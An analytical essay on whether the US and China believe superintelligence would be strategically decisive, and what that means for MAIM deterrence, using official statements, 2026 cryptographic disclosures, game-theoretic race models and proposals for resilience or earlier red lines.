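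The strongest evidence that China sees American AI as a threat comes from an April 2026 article by Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. He listed the great-power technology contest among six threats to China, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) interprets the article as a sign that Beijing thinks AI could reshape the balance of power.

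Chen was more specific in a September article for the Cyberspace Administration's journal. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He wrote that some countries could now find software flaws in large numbers and carry out complex attacks automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

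Chen's article describes a security threat, but not a decisive one. The first of his six risks is that hostile forces will use AI to spread political rumours. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports him saying that algorithms could influence the outcome of battles, which is well short of making nuclear weapons useless. His remedies include security reviews, a monitoring platform, new laws and more research on chips. In Cowhig's English version, *2026* (2026), he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", which implies that China can compete in it.

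China's diplomacy that month also fits a government that intends to catch up. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing turned down American calls for a slowdown, and *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) covers the foreign ministry's response to Amodei's proposal to hold China back. Officials may be more frightened than the public texts suggest, since *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear of a closed American model that China cannot access. But officials could fear one model's hacking abilities without fearing permanent subjugation.

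### What American officials have said

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has come closer than any other official US body to endorsing the view that superintelligence is decisive. In its November 2024 report, it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The comparison implies that being first would matter as much as it did with the atomic bomb. But the commission only advises Congress and doesn't make policy. Its recommendation also expresses a belief about what the US would gain by winning the race, while MAIM deterrence depends on Washington fearing a Chinese project as well.

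The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also emphasizes winning. In the DigiChina forum, Chorzempa quotes its aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which nervous readers in Beijing could easily interpret as a bid for strategic monopoly. But the plan ties economic and military benefits to having the largest AI ecosystem, which a country builds over many years through adoption and exports. That is closer to the gradual competition Mazarr describes than to a race to build a single system.

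American officials have sounded more alarmed in 2026, mostly about particular dangers. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could reshape cyber operations within months. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, December 2026). Those measures would restrain American companies, which suggests he fears the technology itself more than a Chinese victory. Sanders does not speak for the administration, which agreed with China in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

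The United States already openly tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting exports of advanced chips. These controls are much milder than a maiming attack, but they show that a government will accept strained relations and lost trade to hold a rival back without first committing to the view that superintelligence is decisive.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In December 2026, American AI companies disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which gave both governments something more concrete to react to. A country that could secretly read its rivals' communications would have a great advantage over them, so this is a modest version of the kind of breakthrough MAIM is meant to deter. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a December 5 statement that they had told the US government first and were withholding their methods.

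The government treated the weaknesses as a problem for defenders. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). In a joint statement with two other agencies, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to switch quickly.

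A government that hoped to turn the discoveries into a decisive advantage would have had a reason to keep quiet, because a public warning also helps foreign governments protect themselves. Washington gave up some of that advantage to protect its own networks. Officials who believe that AI is a security threat and are not planning around a monopoly would be expected to act this way. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an agency can warn the public while exploiting the same flaws in systems that are slow to change.

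Chinese coverage suggests that China has some of these abilities too. *OpenAI与Anthropic发现密码体系缺陷 呼吁后量子密码迁移* (2026), from the technology outlet Zhidongxi, relayed the American warnings and added that an internal model at the Chinese company MiniMax had found previously unknown flaws in cryptographic algorithms. MiniMax said the model had also turned theoretical attacks into ones that take seconds or minutes. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers. These findings may be much less serious than the American ones, and they come from a company and from universities, so they are not evidence of what the Chinese government believes. But they give Chinese officials a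 reason to doubt that only the United States has these abilities.

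## What happens if the belief is missing, one-sided, late or mistaken

If neither government believes that superintelligence would be decisive, neither has a strong reason to threaten the other's AI projects, and companies build whatever they can afford and regulators allow. The United States and China seem closer to this case than to any other. Without threats, MAIM does nothing to reduce the risk that a company will lose control of its own system. Governments might still slow AI for other reasons. They have restricted human gene editing and nuclear power without believing that either would let one country dominate the world, and voters who worry about jobs, deepfakes or children's safety could push them to restrict AI too. But such rules may limit how companies sell AI more than what they develop.

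### When only one side believes

If only the racing state believes superintelligence is decisive, it races and its rival makes no threat. Delaney describes how China could become that rival. Influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they keep doubting it and are wrong, China might be working on other designs when an American company succeeds. Good spying wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because finding out what a laboratory is doing is easier than predicting how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power.

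Delaney still thinks China would probably notice in time. An intelligence explosion that took months or years would give China a chance to respond, while a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead. So a complete surprise requires either very fast progress or a government that ignores its spies' reports. Lying could also help a state surprise its rivals. Jason Ross Arnold, in his AI Frontiers essay on MAIM's observability problem, points out that a racing state has good reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage.

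If only the threatened state believes superintelligence is decisive, it has a reason to attack, but the other side may think it is bluffing. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, as Delaney notes, so Washington might discount another. China could then sabotage American projects without deterring anyone, while American companies repaired the damage and carried on. This failure would be frustrating because a government that sees little value in superintelligence gives up little by stopping.

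Escalating gradually is meant to show resolve, but the early steps are mostly covert, and Washington can't infer resolve from sabotage it doesn't notice. China might be more convincing if it also restrained its own projects. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but that an offer to slow down together would be easier to accept. An American president could attribute the slowdown to American safety concerns and avoid seeming to surrender.

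### When both sides believe

Shared belief could lead to restraint, a faster race or a preventive war. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) offers a simple model of the choice between restraint and racing. Two identical countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives A, while the other adopts it later and receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

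A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. The table uses invented values of A = 100, B = 50 and x = 0.3, which make the gain 10.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 5 | Payoffs if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 75 each | 75 each |
| One accelerates | 80 for that country, 60 for the other | 65 for that country, 45 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 70 each | 55 each |

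When c is 5, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 70 instead of 75, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 20, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so two countries at the baseline have no reason to leave it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still do the same, since 55 is better than 45. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even governments that agree about the danger need ways to verify each other's restraint.

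In this model, a wide gap between A and B represents the belief that superintelligence is decisive. If both governments came to value being first at 200 instead of 100, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 10 to 30. That exceeds even the higher cost of 20, so they would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. Greater fear of the shared danger would raise c and so weaken the incentive to accelerate.

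The model contains no sabotage, so it can't test MAIM directly, but it is easy to add a penalty for any country that accelerates. In the example with a prize of 200, a penalty above 10 would keep two countries at the baseline if each trusted the other to stay there. If each expected the other to race, the penalty would have to exceed 30. A weak threat might therefore be enough between states that can check on each other, which is an argument for combining MAIM with verification. Delaney recommends research on verification to both supporters and opponents of MAIM, and warns that without verification, a standoff that began well could end with one side secretly breaking out.

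Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the payoffs in the same way, and they leave differing perceptions to future work. Suppose instead that, in the example, one government values being first at 200 while the other still values it at 100, with c at 20. The convinced government accelerates regardless of what its rival does. The unconvinced one would prefer that both held back, but it accelerates too if it expects the other to. One convinced government can therefore start a race, as long as its rival knows it is accelerating.

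People behaved similarly in a series of RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual processes. Those processes include many of the checks that might otherwise catch a mistake.

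A state is most tempted by preventive war when it can't keep up with the leader and has no hope of slowing it down. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI programme and might prefer war if it gave up on sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a side that "rightly or wrongly" thinks it is losing could respond in extreme ways. Root finds that his model of the US-China contest becomes less stable when he adds either the possibility of pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons".

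### When belief comes late or is mistaken

A government that is right about superintelligence in general can still misjudge a particular project. Arnold describes two such errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. American sabotage would then needlessly provoke retaliation. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture, and China would reach superintelligence without anyone having tried to stop it.

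Arnold thinks both errors are likely. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to monitor, but monitoring them doesn't reveal better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, and its release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency understands them, and the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. More spying could make matters worse, because spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its secrets.

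Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that a government's spies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it weren't. Only about 30% of alarms would then be correct. On the illustrative thresholds used earlier, a 30% chance could justify covert sabotage but not a military strike, even if a real project were certain to end in disaster. The spies would also miss one real project in five. They could miss fewer by acting on weaker evidence, but they would then raise more false alarms.

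If states form the belief late, they have less time to correct these errors. A government that suddenly fears a breakthrough must either wait for better information or attack at once, knowing that its rival may be weighing the same choice. Arnold describes the resulting spiral, in which each side thinks it has to strike first because it expects the other to.

A second version of the RAND model suggests another reason to worry about lateness. In this version, Abraham and colleagues have the two countries choose their pace repeatedly, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, they earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, staying at the baseline is stable when

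h / (1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is the return each earns per round while both stay at the baseline, and F is what a country would earn by accelerating alone. With a prize of 200 and c at 20, the part in square brackets equals 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the baseline has to be worth only about 1.1 more per round than accelerating. At 50% the figure is 10, and at 80% it is 40. Governments that recognize the stakes while AGI still seems distant therefore have a better chance of cooperating than governments that recognize them at the last moment.

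In the repeated game, each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so even once. This threat can restrain both countries, but only if they can detect cheating, so Arnold's problem applies here too. Root uses different payoffs and finds that repetition makes competition worse, so it would be unwise to count on repetition to restrain them.

### Whether MAIM causes the instability

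Soon after MAIM's publication, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) predicted in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that it would make these dangers worse. They expected each side to study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia". They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because neither side would know when the critical moment had come. Mazarr quotes this passage in his later essay.

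Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that rational states would attack each other's projects even without MAIM, perhaps early and by mistake, and that MAIM would give those states an understood escalation ladder, inspections and regular talks about red lines. They also see some value in vagueness, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response.

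Their reply works best if both governments already believe that superintelligence is decisive. Both would then be tempted to attack with or without a doctrine, and an escalation ladder with inspections is better than nothing. The reply works much less well for governments that don't yet believe it. Persuading them to adopt MAIM would mean teaching them to see a rival's data centres as a mortal threat, so MAIM would be partly responsible for any hair-trigger readiness to attack.

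Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the condition that kept the peace in the Cold War. Neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, so neither gained by going first. MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack, which rewards whoever attacks early. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly answer that the attacks would mostly be small and covert, as long as small attacks are enough.

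### Making the threat clearer

Supporters of MAIM can try to persuade governments and make their threats easier to understand. Delaney lists policies for someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. One is to raise China's awareness of the risks. The United States would also build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and interfere without missiles. Someone who preferred an American race would instead harden data centres and promise severe retaliation.

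MAIM deterrence needs each government to believe that its rival is afraid and will act, and to fear superintelligence more than it wants to have it. That last condition is difficult to meet because the usual warning, that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the rest, also gives governments a reason to build it first. A warning about loss of control is less likely to start a race.

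Partly persuading a government about superintelligence could be worse than not persuading it at all. An unaware government might still slow AI down because of public anger about jobs, and a fully alert one might conclude that anyone's superintelligence, including its own, would endanger the country. But a government that understands how powerful superintelligence would be, and sees the danger as China getting it first, is likely to race and to treat domestic objections as obstacles to national security. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed even though both superpowers knew how dangerous the weapons were.

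Security arguments can also lead to restraint, as they did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. But a government that accepted all of MAIM's reasoning might still go back to racing if it decided that its own data centres were safe underground, or that China was hiding data centres. An AI disaster wouldn't necessarily persuade it to stop, since officials who blamed terrorists or a foreign power would have another reason to want the best AI first. How much effort to put into persuading governments therefore depends on how likely it is to move them all the way past this middle stage.

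### Lowering the stakes

Mazarr would rather make losing the race to superintelligence less frightening. Under his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would watch foreign AI closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and, most importantly, protect its society and AI infrastructure against attack. He wants a country's means of retaliation to survive any AI-assisted strike, so that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

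Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They see a serious danger in the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than to win the race or slow it. Researchers at RAND have also argued that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition afterwards.

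In the RAND model, these policies raise B, the payoff for coming second. If the prize stays at 200 but B rises from 50 to 150, the gain from accelerating alone drops from 30 to 10, which is less than the cost of 20. So resilience is attractive even to people who expect superintelligence to be enormously valuable, as long as coming second is bearable.

Resilience would work only if governments did not believe that superintelligence is decisive. A government that did believe it might see Mazarr's measures, which include hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, as preparation for a protected bid for dominance, and might attack before the work was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. Mazarr concedes that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, but he expects AI's uneven progress to be obvious enough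 to calm leaders. If he is right, resilience suits the governments of 2026 better than MAIM does, but it would be much riskier to begin after they had become convinced that superintelligence is decisive.

### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis, in an essay for MIRI, would keep deterrence but move the red line. He thinks a line at fully automated AI research comes too late, because AI might go from ordinary automated programming to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, leaving a state very little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Abecassis suggests drawing the line at advanced chip manufacturing, or at the concentration of computing power in data centres, because both are easier to monitor and stop. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

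Drawing the line earlier would also help with a circular problem he finds in MAIM. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Factories and large data centres are easier to observe without a rival's cooperation. But Arnold's example of DeepSeek suggests that watching these sites alone may not be enough, since better algorithms could let a state get further with fewer chips.

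Under this policy, governments would have to be convinced earliest. They would have to risk a confrontation over factories and data centres with many harmless uses, years before any machine had shown what it could do. A strong fear of losing control could again replace belief in decisiveness as their motive, but they would have to apply the line to their own companies too. Abecassis worries that governments may let those companies continue because they don't want to hurt their own chance of winning. He leaves open why, export controls aside, no government already seems to be using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, and what would make one start.
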